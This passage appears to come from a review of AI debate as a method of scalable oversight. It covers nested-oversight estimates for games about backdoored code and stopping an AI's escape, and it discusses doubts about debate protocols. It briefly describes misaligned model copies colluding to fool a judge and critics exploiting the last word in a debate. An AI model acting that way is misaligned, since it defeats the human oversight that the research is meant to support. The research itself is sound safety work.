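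On three of their four sets of questions, Engels and colleagues found that models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at making the judge choose wrongly. This is presumably because extra skill helps both debaters. On the fourth set, neither ability varied much with general rating. Each set had only 20 questions.

They used these ratings to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps.

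| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's far higher success rate is misleading when compared with the other games because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge that guesses is right in half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

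The truth advantage implied by 51.7% depends on the number of steps. In a single debate, it would be only about 12 Elo points, compared with roughly 200 in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates. Over two steps, it would be much larger, because the judge would have to be right about 72% of the time at each step.

These figures are also extrapolations, because no pair of models had a gap of 400 points. The widest gap, between a small Llama and a 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, was 274. The estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line and that the debaters actually oppose each other. The decline as the gap grows is plausible, but the study is too small for a developer to infer how large a gap is safe.

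### Hopes and doubts

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind are among the more hopeful. In their post for a wider audience, they argue that developers will need AI judges in any case, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, which people can't read quickly enough, and because no automatic test exists for qualities such as code maintainability. They suspect that strong training will lead models to find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this, as the critic did in their experiments. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging answers themselves.

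For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend beyond mathematics to tasks without checkable answers. On those tasks, they propose to measure progress with a more powerful model kept out of the training, which helps only if that model's judgement is sound. Debate also requires both players to try to win. Two copies of a model that is already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so the researchers want to start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

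Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about tasks without checkable answers, although three of the four also wrote the 2025 safety case sketch. Safety research is full of these tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting a question into sub-claims helps only if the sub-claims are easier to judge than the question, and experts will still disagree on some of them.

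Combining the answers is a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of concluding this even if the model was unsafe. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten would call an unsafe model safe is about 6 in a million, but it could be as high as 30% if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing debate protocol handles this well. The honest side could win a debate about every paper, and the company could still be badly overconfident that the model is safe.

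Developers may also never finish repairing the rules of debate. In the smaller training project of 2026, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution in its first speech and then condemned it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers suggested penalising critics for objections the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing. Panels of judges are another possible repair, but Carro and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested them.

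The history of debate gives this doubt some support. Obfuscated arguments undermined the original protocol. Prover-estimator debate addressed this problem but requires stable arguments, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic's length to stop it from overwhelming the judge. The theoretical fixes come with proofs, but the word limit has only worked in one set of experiments on one kind of problem. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the related concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

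Buhl and colleagues suggest combining evidence from debate with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals, so that several imperfect arguments could together make a decent case that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues' reasoning implies that this works only if the arguments don't share flaws.
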